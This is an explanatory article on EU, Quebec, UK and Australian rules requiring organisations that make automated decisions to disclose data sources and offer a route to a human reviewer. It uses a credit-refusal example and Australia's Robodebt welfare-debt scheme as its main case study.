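# Automated decisions: telling people where the data came from and how to reach someone who can change the outcome

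## The two duties: disclosing data sources and providing a route to a human

An automated decision is a decision about a person, with legal or similarly significant effects, that an organisation makes without meaningful human involvement. Banks, employers, delivery platforms and welfare agencies make them. To challenge one, a person needs to know what data the organisation used and where it came from, and needs a way to reach an employee who can change the result. Data protection laws in the European Union, Quebec and elsewhere require some version of both, but as separate duties on separate timetables, so a person can easily get one without the other.

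Suppose a woman applies for an €8,000 loan on a lender's website and enters her income, rent and employer. The lender's software fetches her file from a credit bureau, calculates a score from all this information, and rejects her about twenty seconds later because the score is below a threshold. She doesn't know that the bureau's file includes an unpaid phone bill belonging to another customer with the same name. To get the refusal reversed, she has to find out that a record of unpaid debt counted against her and which bureau supplied it, then get the correction to someone at the lender who can approve the loan. If the lender tells her only that her "credit history" fell short, she won't know which bureau to contact. Even if the bureau corrects its file, she won't get the loan unless someone at the lender reopens her application.

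The lender in this example is the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, so it owes her both duties. The bureau is a *data source*, the person, organisation, database or device from which the controller obtained data for the decision. It is also a *vendor*, a company that supplies the decision system, score or data to the organisation dealing with the individual. To *contest* the refusal is to challenge it and ask the lender to change it. She needs a *contact route* to do this, which is a link, form, phone number or named person through which she can ask for a review. She also needs a *reviewer*, the employee who carries out the review and has authority to alter the decision. An American lender would also have to send her an *adverse action notice*, which US law requires when a company refuses somebody credit, work or similar, or offers worse terms.

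The terms *human involvement* and *human intervention* also look alike but have different legal consequences. Human involvement means that a person takes part in making the decision before it takes effect. Human intervention means that a person who can change an automated decision reviews it at the request of the individual affected.

### What "data source" can mean

People use the phrase loosely, for at least three different things:

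- the items of data that went into the decision (her income, her rent, the unpaid phone bill);
- whoever supplied those items (she supplied the first two, the bureau supplied the third);
- the data that trained the model, which here would be the records of thousands of earlier borrowers and whether they repaid.

Laws on automated decisions usually cover the data items used in a decision and their supplier, but mostly leave out the training data because it describes other people. A right of access gives a loan applicant the data about herself, not a file of other borrowers' repayments. She can ask how the scoring works in general terms, but no provision of EU data protection law entitles her to a list of the datasets behind the model merely because the model scored her.

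That omission matters in some disputes. In *Fully automated decision making AI systems*, a 2019 post for the UK's data protection regulator, Binns and Gallo described two ways a machine-learning system can be wrong about an individual even when it is accurate overall. The individual may be an outlier, with too few similar people in the training data for the model to predict well. Or the designers may have made a choice that happens to hurt this person, such as sorting applicants into an age band of 20 to 39 when narrower bands would have produced a quite different prediction. In both cases, all the data about the applicant could be correct and she could know every supplier, yet only a reviewer at the lender could find the fault.

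### The GDPR, step by step

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018, spreads the two duties over four articles.

Article 13 covers data that the controller collects from the person. When collecting it, the controller must give its identity, contact details, purposes and other facts. If it makes automated decisions regulated by Article 22, it must also disclose this, along with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 contains no duty to name a source, since the person presumably knows what she typed. But in separate guidelines on transparency, the EU's data protection authorities also treated data gathered by observing someone, such as through sensors or tracking software, as collected from that person. A lender that records the model of an applicant's phone therefore does not have to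 name a source under Article 13, even if she doesn't know that her phone supplied any data.

The duty to name the source is in Article 14, which covers data that the controller obtained elsewhere. The controller must state which categories of data it holds and "from which source the personal data originate", including whether the source was publicly accessible. Under the authorities' transparency guidelines, the controller should name the specific source unless that is impossible, and having combined several sources is not a sufficient excuse if it could still trace the item with some effort. Where tracing is impossible, a recital to the GDPR lets the controller give general information instead. The controller must provide all this within a reasonable period of at most one month, or by its first communication with the person if it is using the data to communicate with her. Exceptions include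 cases where the person already has the information and cases where a law expressly requires the controller to obtain the data.

Article 15 gives a right of access on request. Under Article 15(1)(g), the controller must give the person "any available information" about the source of data it did not collect from them. The word "available" limits the right to what the controller has, so if the lender merges feeds from three vendors and keeps no record of which one sent which entry, it may have little to disclose. Under Article 15(1)(h), the controller must again explain the existence, logic and consequences of automated decision-making. She is also entitled to a copy of the data, which would finally reveal the phone bill. The controller has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex.

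Together, these rules leave a gap in timing. The GDPR requires the lender to disclose its data sources when it collects data and when it answers an access request, but not when it makes a decision. The lender can satisfy Articles 13 and 14 with a privacy notice that the applicant clicked past before she filled in the form, and that notice describes what the lender does with applicants in general. When she is refused twenty seconds later, nothing in the four articles expressly requires the refusal page to list the data behind the decision or to name the bureau. To learn what happened in her own case, she has to make an access request. If she makes it on 1 March, the lender has until 1 April to answer, or until 1 June if it claims the extension. Rijo (2026) wrote in *Explaining automated decision-making* that access requests are how most people discover that such a decision took place at all.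 He gave no figures, but the rules make his claim plausible.

Article 22 of the GDPR provides the route to a human. It covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of two examples in the recitals. The article permits such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Decisions that use health data, ethnicity or other special categories of data face a stricter test. When the controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When the controller relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards, so a benefits claimant may have to look for them in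 a national statute rather than in the GDPR.

The duty to disclose the source is also broader. It applies to personal data generally, whether a machine or a person made the decision, while the duty to provide human intervention under Article 22(3) applies only to automated decisions. A lender can lawfully avoid the second duty by having a loan officer decide each refusal, but it would still have to name the credit bureau. The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a bureau's credit score can itself be an automated decision.

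### What makes a review real

Article 22(3) does not define human intervention. The working definition comes from guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them on the day the GDPR began to apply. The guidelines are not law, but the authorities that adopted them also investigate complaints and impose fines.

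According to the guidelines, as quoted by Binns and Gallo, the review must come from someone with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", and it should include a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data", including anything new that the person supplies. These conditions rule out some common arrangements. A call-centre agent who can only read the refusal aloud and log a complaint lacks the authority to change the decision. An agent who is allowed to override it lacks the capability if they can't see the bureau file and don't know how the score works. An employee who resubmits the same application to the same software hasn't assessed the data, because the software will produce the same score from the same wrong phone bill.

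Binns and Gallo add that a reviewer's capability depends on choices the organisation makes before anyone complains. A system built from a few if-then rules is easy to check because the reviewer can see which rule was applied. A model with hundreds of inputs and non-linear interactions may be as hard for the reviewer to understand as for the applicant, and if it is too complex to explain, it may also be too complex to contest or review. They therefore advise organisations to plan for review at the design stage, with a model and a screen that reviewers can interpret, and to give staff training, incentives and actual permission to override the system. Incentives matter because reviewers are unlikely to override the system often if their manager counts overrides as errors.

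The guidelines apply nearly the same test to human involvement as to human intervention, which is one reason people confuse them. For a decision to fall outside Article 22, somebody with the authority and competence to change it has to consider the relevant data before it takes effect. As Rijo notes, a decision stays within the article if an employee simply rubber-stamps every score. Involvement and intervention differ in when the person acts and in how many cases. A lender that relies on human involvement needs someone to meaningfully review every application. One that relies on human intervention can let the software decide them all and have a person review only the decisions that applicants dispute. This is much cheaper, but it works only if applicants know that they can dispute a refusal and can find out how.

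The GDPR says little about that last step. Article 13 lists several rights that a notice must mention, including access, correction and erasure, but not human intervention. Article 12 requires controllers to "facilitate" the exercise of the right and to report within a month what they have done about a request, with the same possible extension as for access. Neither article mentions putting a link or phone number on the refusal. The Working Party's guidelines go further, calling for a simple way to exercise the rights. They also recommend, as good practice, a link to an appeals process when the controller delivers the decision, with agreed timescales and a named contact point.

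The guidelines also give an example of a lender that rejects an application based on a credit score. The lender explains the main characteristics it considered, where the information came from and why it was relevant, and gives contact details for asking it to reconsider. This single communication fulfils both duties. However, the authorities offered it as an illustration of good compliance, and a lender that spreads the same content across a privacy notice, an access response and a help page can fairly argue that it has met the letter of the regulation.

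### Quebec's section 12.1

Section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act, in force since September 2023, applies to any business that uses personal information to make a decision based exclusively on automated processing. The business must tell the person, no later than when it communicates the decision, that the decision was automated. If the person asks, it must also disclose the personal information it used, the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and the person's right to have that information corrected. The business must also give the person a chance to submit observations to a staff member who is "in a position to review the decision". Public bodies in the province have a parallel duty under a separate act.

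For the loan applicant, this would be better than the GDPR in one respect, because the refusal itself tells her that software made the decision, which gives her a reason to ask for more. The statute also requires that the person who hears her be able to change the decision, a requirement found only in guidelines in the EU. And it does not distinguish between contract, consent and legal authorisation as EU law does, so the opportunity to be heard does not depend on which ground the business relied on.

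Section 12.1 is narrower in other respects. It entitles her to the information the business used, which would reveal the phone bill, but it does not itself require the business to name the bureau that supplied it. Its last sentence guarantees an opportunity to submit observations. The wording leaves open whether the employee must then reassess the whole file, as expected under the European guidelines, and sets no deadline for the employee's answer.

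### The Digital Omnibus: no change as of December 2026

The EU may yet rewrite parts of these articles. The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The European Commission's text dates from 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Three of the proposed changes to the GDPR concern automated decisions.

The largest proposed change concerns Article 22. The Working Party had read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The Commission proposed to recast it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to loosen the contract exception. Under the current guidelines, an automated decision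 is not "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work as well, so a refused loan applicant can argue that a loan officer could have handled her case. Under the proposal, the fact that a human could have made the decision would no longer count against the lender. The rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision would stay, so there would be more automated decisions under the same safeguards, and it would matter more that those safeguards work.

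A second change would excuse some controllers from the Article 13 notice when the person can be assumed to know the basics already, as with a craftsman's customers. It would not help the lender, because the exemption excludes any controller that makes automated decisions under Article 22. Third, the Commission proposed letting controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, when the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An applicant who requests her file to overturn a refusal is arguably both protecting her data and pursuing a loan, and a lender reluctant to comply would have an incentive to cite only the loan. Of the changes, this one therefore bears most directly on source disclosure, even though it leaves the wording of Article 15 unchanged.

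The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council compromise appeared to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 22 June, again described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to such decisions, but kept the looser contract exception. For access requests, it changed the test to whether the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as asking in the hope of provoking a refusal and then claiming compensation. It did not amend Article 14, which contains the duty to name the source. That draft never became the Council's position. Tar's *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* (2026) reported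 that it came off the ambassadors' agenda within days because it lacked support.

The member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, which the Irish presidency announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). This does not change the law by itself. White noted in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks between the institutions can begin only once Parliament has its own position, and Rudl gave February as the expected date in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* (7 December 2026) that Parliament had paused its work on the file because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP, so even that date may slip. For now, a refused applicant in the EU still has the rights that Articles 13, 14, 15 and 22 gave her in 2018.

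## Australia's Robodebt scheme: averaged income data and letters without a phone number

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2020 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The department, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, compared old benefit records with tax records and billed people when the two didn't match. It told people that the income figures came from the tax office, but not how its software would use those figures. Until 20 January 2017, the first letter from its online system also left out the phone number of the staff who could correct the figures.

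### How averaging created debts

Australian unemployment and student payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office usually holds a single figure for a year's pay from each employer, with start and end dates for the job. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, described how the department's software got from one to the other. He was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. When the online version started in July 2016, it worked like this:

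1. The department sent the tax office the names, birth dates and addresses of everyone who had received income support in a given year, and the tax office sent back what employers had reported paying them.
2. Software compared each person's total pay with the total they had reported to Centrelink, and selected cases by the size of the gap and the time spent on benefits.
3. The department wrote to the person, giving them 21 days to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's figures.
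4. If the person didn't reply, accepted the figures or filled in only some fortnights, the software spread the unexplained income evenly over the dates the employer had given.
5. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight, treated any excess as a debt, and issued a notice.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a shop from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She loses the job, claims benefits from January to June, and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer gives the tax office the correct total but mistakenly lists her as employed for the whole tax year, July to June. The scheme divides the A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and treats her as earning A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

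In a simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 60 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. On an assumed income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been due only A$10, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$540 for each fortnight, or A$7,020 in total. A ten per cent recovery fee could add another A$702. She owes nothing, but the annual income figure is correct, so she will probably confirm it if the department asks.

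Accurate employment dates would have saved her, but they don't help people whose pay varies. Glenn gives the example of a student who works two weeks in every holiday and whose employer reports one continuous job. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later royal commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that the method assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Averaging could also make a debt too small. The department told Glenn that it had never modelled how often averaging produced errors in either direction. Yet its own analysis in 2014 had found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

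Income averaging predated Robodebt. Before July 2015, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 high-risk cases a year. They asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Their guidelines allowed averaging only after they had tried every possible means of finding the actual income. Under Robodebt, the department stopped asking employers and left people to find payslips from as far back as 2010. It expected to carry out about 783,000 of these reviews in 2016–17.

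Robodebt used no machine learning; its software applied fixed rules that officials had written. The debts were still automated decisions, because when someone didn't reply, the software calculated the amount and issued the notice without an official looking at the case. The data also came from a third party and could be wrong, just as a credit bureau's can. Binns and Gallo's point that a reviewer can easily check a system of simple rules applies here too. Of the nine complaints that Glenn described, seven ended with a smaller debt or none after the person supplied better information or an officer reassessed the case. Together those seven debts fell from A$20,689 to A$1,717. The cases show that the errors were easy to find once someone looked at a person's actual pay, but Glenn picked them to illustrate problems, so they don't show how far the average debt was wrong.

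### What recipients learned about the figures

The department enclosed the tax office's figures with its first letter, so recipients saw both the supplier and the numbers before the decision. A refused loan applicant in the EU can't count on being told that much about the data source. But the letter didn't explain averaging. The department warned only that it would update the person's details with the enclosed information if they didn't go online. Glenn found that the online system also didn't clearly explain the method or warn that it could be inaccurate.

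The wording made this worse, because the department asked people to "confirm" their income information and many thought they were being asked whether the annual total was right. The National Social Security Rights Network, a group of community legal centres, told a Senate committee that some people confirmed the figure and others ignored the letter because the figure was correct (Parliament of Australia, *Communicating with Centrelink*). Either response led to averaging. One of Glenn's complainants, a casual security guard he calls Mr S, said he had claimed benefits only for periods without work. He confirmed the tax office's data online on 22 October 2016, and the next day he received a letter saying he owed A$3,777.43. He later entered more detail, and the debt fell to zero.

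Some people never saw the letter. The department sent it to their last known address or to their account on myGov, the government's online portal, although many had left the benefit system years earlier. One recipient told the Parliament of Australia committee that the message in his inbox was marked "general". The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, estimated that more than 6,500 people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The department said that about 5,000 hadn't received the initial letter because their addresses were out of date.

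Explanations were also hard to get afterwards. A man whom Glenn calls Mr J rang several times about a debt of A$92.28, but nobody could tell him how the department had calculated it. Replying to his compensation claim, the department conceded that its officers' inability to explain the debt pointed to a "knowledge gap".

### The missing phone number

The department had a free helpline staffed by its compliance team. Letters sent under the interim process that began in July 2015, when officers still calculated debts by hand, asked people to call it. The department dropped the number from the standard first letter when the online system replaced this process, and restored it only on 20 January 2017. Until then, people could find the number in the online system's help section, if they reached it, or on the debt notice, which came after the decision.

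Glenn records no reason for the omission. The most likely reason is that the department wanted people to use the website. In September 2016 it told staff that it preferred people to complete reviews online, and much of the expected saving came from having people enter their own data. Glenn's office recommended adding the phone number at a briefing on 6 January 2017. Two weeks later it appeared in bold on the first page of the letter, but in the February redesign the department moved it to the back page in ordinary type. Glenn recommended moving it back to the front.

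Without the number, people called Centrelink's general lines, where they waited longer and reached staff with little training in the system. Many of their files carried an instruction to refer them to their online account. Staff also had instructions to pass anyone in difficulty to the helpline, but they didn't always do so. Mr R, another complainant, said he told a complaints officer that he didn't know how to use the system and asked to see someone at an office. He said the officer ​refused him an appointment and told him he would have to use a computer there without help. The department had no record of the call, but Glenn was satisfied that it took place. A week later Mr R reached someone who took his details over the phone, and he turned out to have no debt.

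Even the compliance team couldn't always help. On 5 December 2016, after a call of more than 47 minutes, a staff member told Mr J that there seemed to be an error and he didn't need to do anything. Two days later he got a letter demanding payment. He spent another half hour on the phone with a compliance officer, who suggested that he visit an office to get his login details. He went, and said the website kept crashing. The department removed the debt once he read out his earnings.

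The tax data showed Ms H working for one business throughout 2010–11, though she had left in November 2010, and the software produced a debt of A$5,874.53. She uploaded bank statements and a contract, but a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked there all year, and she soon received a debt collector's demand. Staff sent her back to the website, then told her that she could do nothing without payslips and a separation certificate. Yet Centrelink had rung the business in December 2010 and confirmed her leaving date, and the record of that call was in her file, where a reviewer could have found it. Staff did a full manual reassessment in January 2017 and reduced the debt to zero.

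A request for reassessment didn't necessarily lead to a review by someone able to change the result either. Ms D asked for one online on 3 November 2016. She said a text message arrived at two o'clock the next morning telling her the department had reviewed the debt and upheld it. After she handed in her payslips and asked again, a specialist cut the debt from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21.

These problems weren't limited to the cases that reached the Ombudsman. Schneider, a law reform specialist at the advocacy body Economic Justice Australia, wrote in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that for some periods the letters had no contact number, and that people often couldn't resolve their problem by phone or at an office. The harm could be severe. Ms C, whose debt eventually fell from A$4,386.09 to A$507.55, wrote to the minister that she had lost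 her job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts. Two mothers told the royal commission about sons who had died by suicide after the department pursued them. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the commission was confident that these were not the only such deaths.

### Why the department steered people online

The department's main argument was cost. Each year its data matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies, and officers could investigate only about one in fifteen. The department reasoned that if people entered their own earnings on a website, it could review all of them, including the backlog of discrepancies since 2010–11. In an internal paper from June 2014, officials also suggested promoting the plan as a way to spare employers from having to find payroll records.

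The department's experience with the manual process was weak evidence that people could cope with the website alone. The 2015 pilot seemed encouraging because half of the people who contacted the department chose to go ahead with the tax office's figures, and appeals were below the normal rate. But Glenn pointed out that in the interim process that followed, everyone who responded had spoken to a compliance officer who could listen, use judgement and enter the data for them. The online version removed that conversation.

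Officials also blamed people for not responding. The department told the Parliament of Australia committee that, in another payment area, it had sent about 300,000 reminders in a year, and 65,000 people ended up with a debt because they hadn't updated their details. About 21,000 of those debts later fell to zero, which means about a third of them had never existed. The department took this as proof of how hard it is to get people to engage, but the committee concluded that when so many people fail to answer, the communication problem lies with the department.

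According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the royal commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, called the online part of the scheme "an abject failure" that forced the department running it to bring in large numbers of short-term and agency workers to handle enquiries. The government stopped expecting almost everyone to complete the review online. The scheme could not deliver the promised savings because it needed the extra staff and because officials had overestimated the number and size of the debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency make itself easy to deal with online, in person or by telephone, allowing for people who lack technology or digital skills. It also called for more face-to-face help for vulnerable people.

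A phone number helps only people who call, and about 60 per cent of the people in the 2015 pilot never responded, far more than the department had assumed in its budget plans. For people who don't call, the outcome depends on what the software does by default, and Robodebt's software averaged their income data.

### Debts, repayments and legal findings

In 2016, the department sent debt notices under the online system to 126,571 people. A Senate inquiry's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people in total, and that the government pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. In a July 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese put the number of victims above 500,000.

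The government collected most of that money and later returned it. In a class action settlement that the Federal Court approved in June 2021, the government agreed to refund about A$751 million, cancel the debts it had not yet recovered, and pay A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The scheme was legally flawed because the law bases the benefit on fortnightly income, and an annual average doesn't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised in 2014 that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with it. On 8 March 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal held in one person's case that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence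 of a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it kept using averages. In September 2019 it received an opinion from the Solicitor-General, and the next month its barristers advised that it had no properly arguable defence to a claim by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had billed. In November the government stopped raising debts solely on averages, and the Federal Court declared Amato's debt unlawful. The scheme closed on 30 June 2020.

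The Ombudsman's 2017 conclusion that the debts were accurate, given the information the department held, is no longer reliable. The royal commission found that Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice from Glenn's office, then supplied the advice with a false assurance that the scheme had been changed to address the concerns. His account of the letters and phone calls is still reliable because it rests on other evidence, including case files, call records and the letters themselves.

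The Ombudsman's recommendations had some effect. The department began sending letters by registered post, telephoning people who hadn't completed the review, accepting bank statements, and requiring a manual step before averaging. In a follow-up report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress". But the department still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debts in the three financial years from 2017–18, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The Ombudsman's draft of the 2019 report had included a section on whether the scheme was legal, but he removed it after the department's secretary told him that the legal position was not uncertain. Better letters and easier access to staff had helped some people get wrong debts corrected, while the department kept using an unlawful method for others.

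### The reforms and Australian Privacy Principle 1.7

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations on automated decisions. First, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said that where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain in plain language how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Second, it suggested a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use.

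The Australian Government published its response on 13 November 2023, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a staff guide from Services Australia, the agency that took over from the department. The government accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 numbered recommendations, but this political commitment did not itself give anyone a right to a review.

A narrower change came through privacy law. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 adds Australian Privacy Principle 1.7, which takes effect on 10 December 2026. It applies to government agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act when three conditions are met. The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one. The program uses personal information about the individual. And the decision could reasonably be expected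 to affect that person's rights or interests significantly. The organisation must then state in its privacy policy:

- the kinds of personal information the programs use;
- the kinds of decisions they make on their own;
- the kinds of decisions in which they do something substantially and directly related to the outcome.

This provision is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers programs that only assist a human decision-maker. It would have covered Robodebt both before and after the department added its manual step, because the phrase "computer program" includes simple rules as well as machine learning.

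But Principle 1.7 would not have done much for the woman with the A$7,020 debt. The department could have complied by stating in a general privacy policy that its programs use employment income to make decisions about welfare debts. It doesn't require an organisation to name its data sources, explain a calculation such as averaging, tell someone that a program decided their case, or put a phone number on the letter. Other privacy principles help a little. Principle 5 requires reasonable steps to tell people that an organisation has collected their information from someone else, and Principle 12 lets them ask for access to it.

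Principle 1.7 also gives no right to human review. Welfare recipients have that right under social security law, which lets them ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal, as they could throughout Robodebt. Someone turned down by a private company would have to seek a review through the company's complaints process or the rules for its industry. In 2023, the Attorney-General's Department's review of the Privacy Act proposed that people should at least be able to ask for meaningful information about how such decisions are made, but Parliament did not include that right in the 2024 Act.

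## The United Kingdom's safeguards and the regulator's advice on websites

A web page that refuses a loan without a link to a member of staff has much the same fault as Centrelink's letter without a phone number. Binns and Gallo wrote in a 2019 post for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that when an organisation delivers a solely automated decision through a website, the page should contain "a link or clear information" for contacting a member of staff who can intervene, "without any undue delays or complications". A link that appeared only in the privacy notice would not meet this standard, nor would a link on the refusal page to a general enquiries form if the applicant then had to argue with staff to reach someone who could approve the loan.

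### Why the link matters, and what to record

Binns and Gallo expected many challenges to be justified because of outliers and questionable design choices, such as wide age bands. They pointed out that a design choice may come into question only when someone challenges a decision. The organisation therefore needs the link too, since its engineers might otherwise never learn that the bands were a problem.

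They also connected the link to the explanation next to it. People need enough information to judge whether to ask for a review and on what grounds, and those who get too little are more likely to ask for one anyway.

The advice on records goes into more detail than the GDPR. An organisation should record every decision its AI system makes, whether the person asked for human intervention, expressed a view or contested the decision, and whether the decision changed as a result. If reviewers regularly change decisions, the organisation should amend the system. It might add the corrected cases to the training data, collect more data about people like those the system made mistakes about, or change the model's inputs. If the mistakes are serious or frequent, it may have to suspend the system.

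Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 people in a year, 200 of them ask for a review, and reviewers reverse 80 refusals. If 50 of the 80 involved a credit bureau file that mixed up two customers, the lender can search the 9,800 unreviewed refusals for the same fault. It can't conclude that 40 per cent of all its refusals were wrong, because people with a good case are probably more likely to ask. It should also find out why only 2 per cent of refused applicants requested a review, since the others may have accepted the result or may not have found the link. To do either, it needs records of both the decisions and the requests.

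The post was part of a consultation on how to audit AI systems, so it had no legal force. The ICO's general guidance under the old law contained similar but looser advice. In *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*, the ICO told organisations that "it makes sense" to explain how to ask for a review when they provide the decision. It largely repeated the Working Party's test for reviewers, which covered authority, capability and attention to new evidence. The checklist in a shorter ICO guide, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, also covered data sources and authorised staff.

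The longer guidance includes a sample refusal notice. It states that an automated scoring system made the decision using the information the applicant provided "as well as" other data, which the organisation has to specify. It also includes an appeal form she can return electronically or by post, the number of days the review panel will take, and the kinds of evidence that may help. The ICO also described an insurer that lets customers inspect and correct the data in their profiles. With similar access, the loan applicant could have found the other customer's phone bill before the lender scored her.

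### What Articles 22A to 22D changed

The UK kept the GDPR as the "UK GDPR" when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles don't apply to decisions made before that date.

Under the old article, an organisation needed one of the three grounds that still apply in the EU: contract, law or explicit consent. Now, as Leiu (2026) explains in *Automated decision-making*, it can rely on almost any of the lawful bases for processing personal data. These include "legitimate interests", where the organisation weighs its interests against the person's. The change probably matters little to an online lender, which could already argue that automation was necessary for entering into a loan contract, but it matters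 more to organisations that had none of the three grounds.

Two restrictions remain, both in Article 22B. An organisation can't base an automated decision on health, ethnicity or other special category data unless it meets stricter conditions, such as explicit consent. It also can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies. Organisations using that list don't have to weigh the effect on the individual.

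Article 22C contains the safeguards. The text, in the chapter of the UK GDPR headed *Rights of the data subject*, requires the controller to have measures that:

- provide the person with information about the automated decisions it has taken in relation to them;
- enable the person to make representations about those decisions;
- enable the person to obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller";
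- enable the person to contest the decisions.

These four safeguards apply whichever lawful basis the controller uses, so a benefits claimant and a loan applicant have the same protections, which isn't guaranteed in the EU. According to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the duties fall on the organisation that uses the output to decide about someone, including foreign organisations offering AI-enabled services to people in the UK. The controller therefore can't leave them to the company that sold it the software. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

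The information safeguard partly closes the timing gap that the EU rules leave. A UK lender has to tell the applicant about the decision it made in her case, even if she never makes an access request. But Article 22C doesn't specify when the lender must tell her or mention data sources, links or phone numbers. The closest requirement is in Article 12, reproduced in Eduverse's *Rights of the data subject*, which requires communications under these articles to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible". An applicant who had to search a help centre to learn why the lender refused her could reasonably argue that the information wasn't easily accessible.

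Police and other law enforcement bodies have a separate version of the rules, with exemptions for purposes such as national security. According to the government's summary, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an agency that uses an exemption must have a person reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The agency must do this even if no one asks, whereas a refused loan applicant has to request it.

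### "Must" and "should" in the March 2026 draft

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May (ICO, 2026). The guidance uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, so the verb affects how firmly an applicant can insist on something. The chapter on safeguards for automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ICO, 2026), divides the main points as follows.

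| | The organisation must | The organisation should |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Give clear information about this person's decision, how it reached it and the actual impact | Include which factors contributed, whether it used profiling, and whether another controller's data influenced the decision |
| Contact route | Explain how to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Explain this when it provides the decision |
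| Review | Ensure that a human reviews the decision and could change it | Use a trained, qualified reviewer with authority, who sees all the relevant data and considers new evidence |
| Records | (no separate "must") | Keep an audit trail, record how the human reviewed the decision, and monitor how often reviews change the result |
| Deadline | Act without undue delay and within one month | Take the time limits into account when designing the process |

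The ICO wants "decision-specific information about the actual outcome", not just a repeat of the privacy notice. It says someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. This could show the woman with the wrong phone bill that an unpaid debt counted against her.

She might still not learn which credit reference agency to contact. The draft advises the lender to say whether a third party's data influenced the decision, but the lender could do that by writing only "We also used information from a credit reference agency," and the UK has several. To get the name, she would have to use the separate rules about data sources and either find it in a privacy notice or make an access request. An access request may now take longer, because the 2025 Act lets organisations pause the deadline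 while they wait for information they need from the requester. The Act also limits their search to what is reasonable and proportionate. The ICO could fix much of this by adding the supplier's name to its list of what a refusal notice should contain.

The contact route has a similar weakness. An organisation "must" explain how to challenge a decision, but only "should" do so when it gives the decision. This is firmer than "it makes sense" in the old guidance, but a lender that emailed the instructions a week after refusing someone would not clearly break a "must". The regulator therefore expects Binns and Gallo's link on the results page but does not require it.

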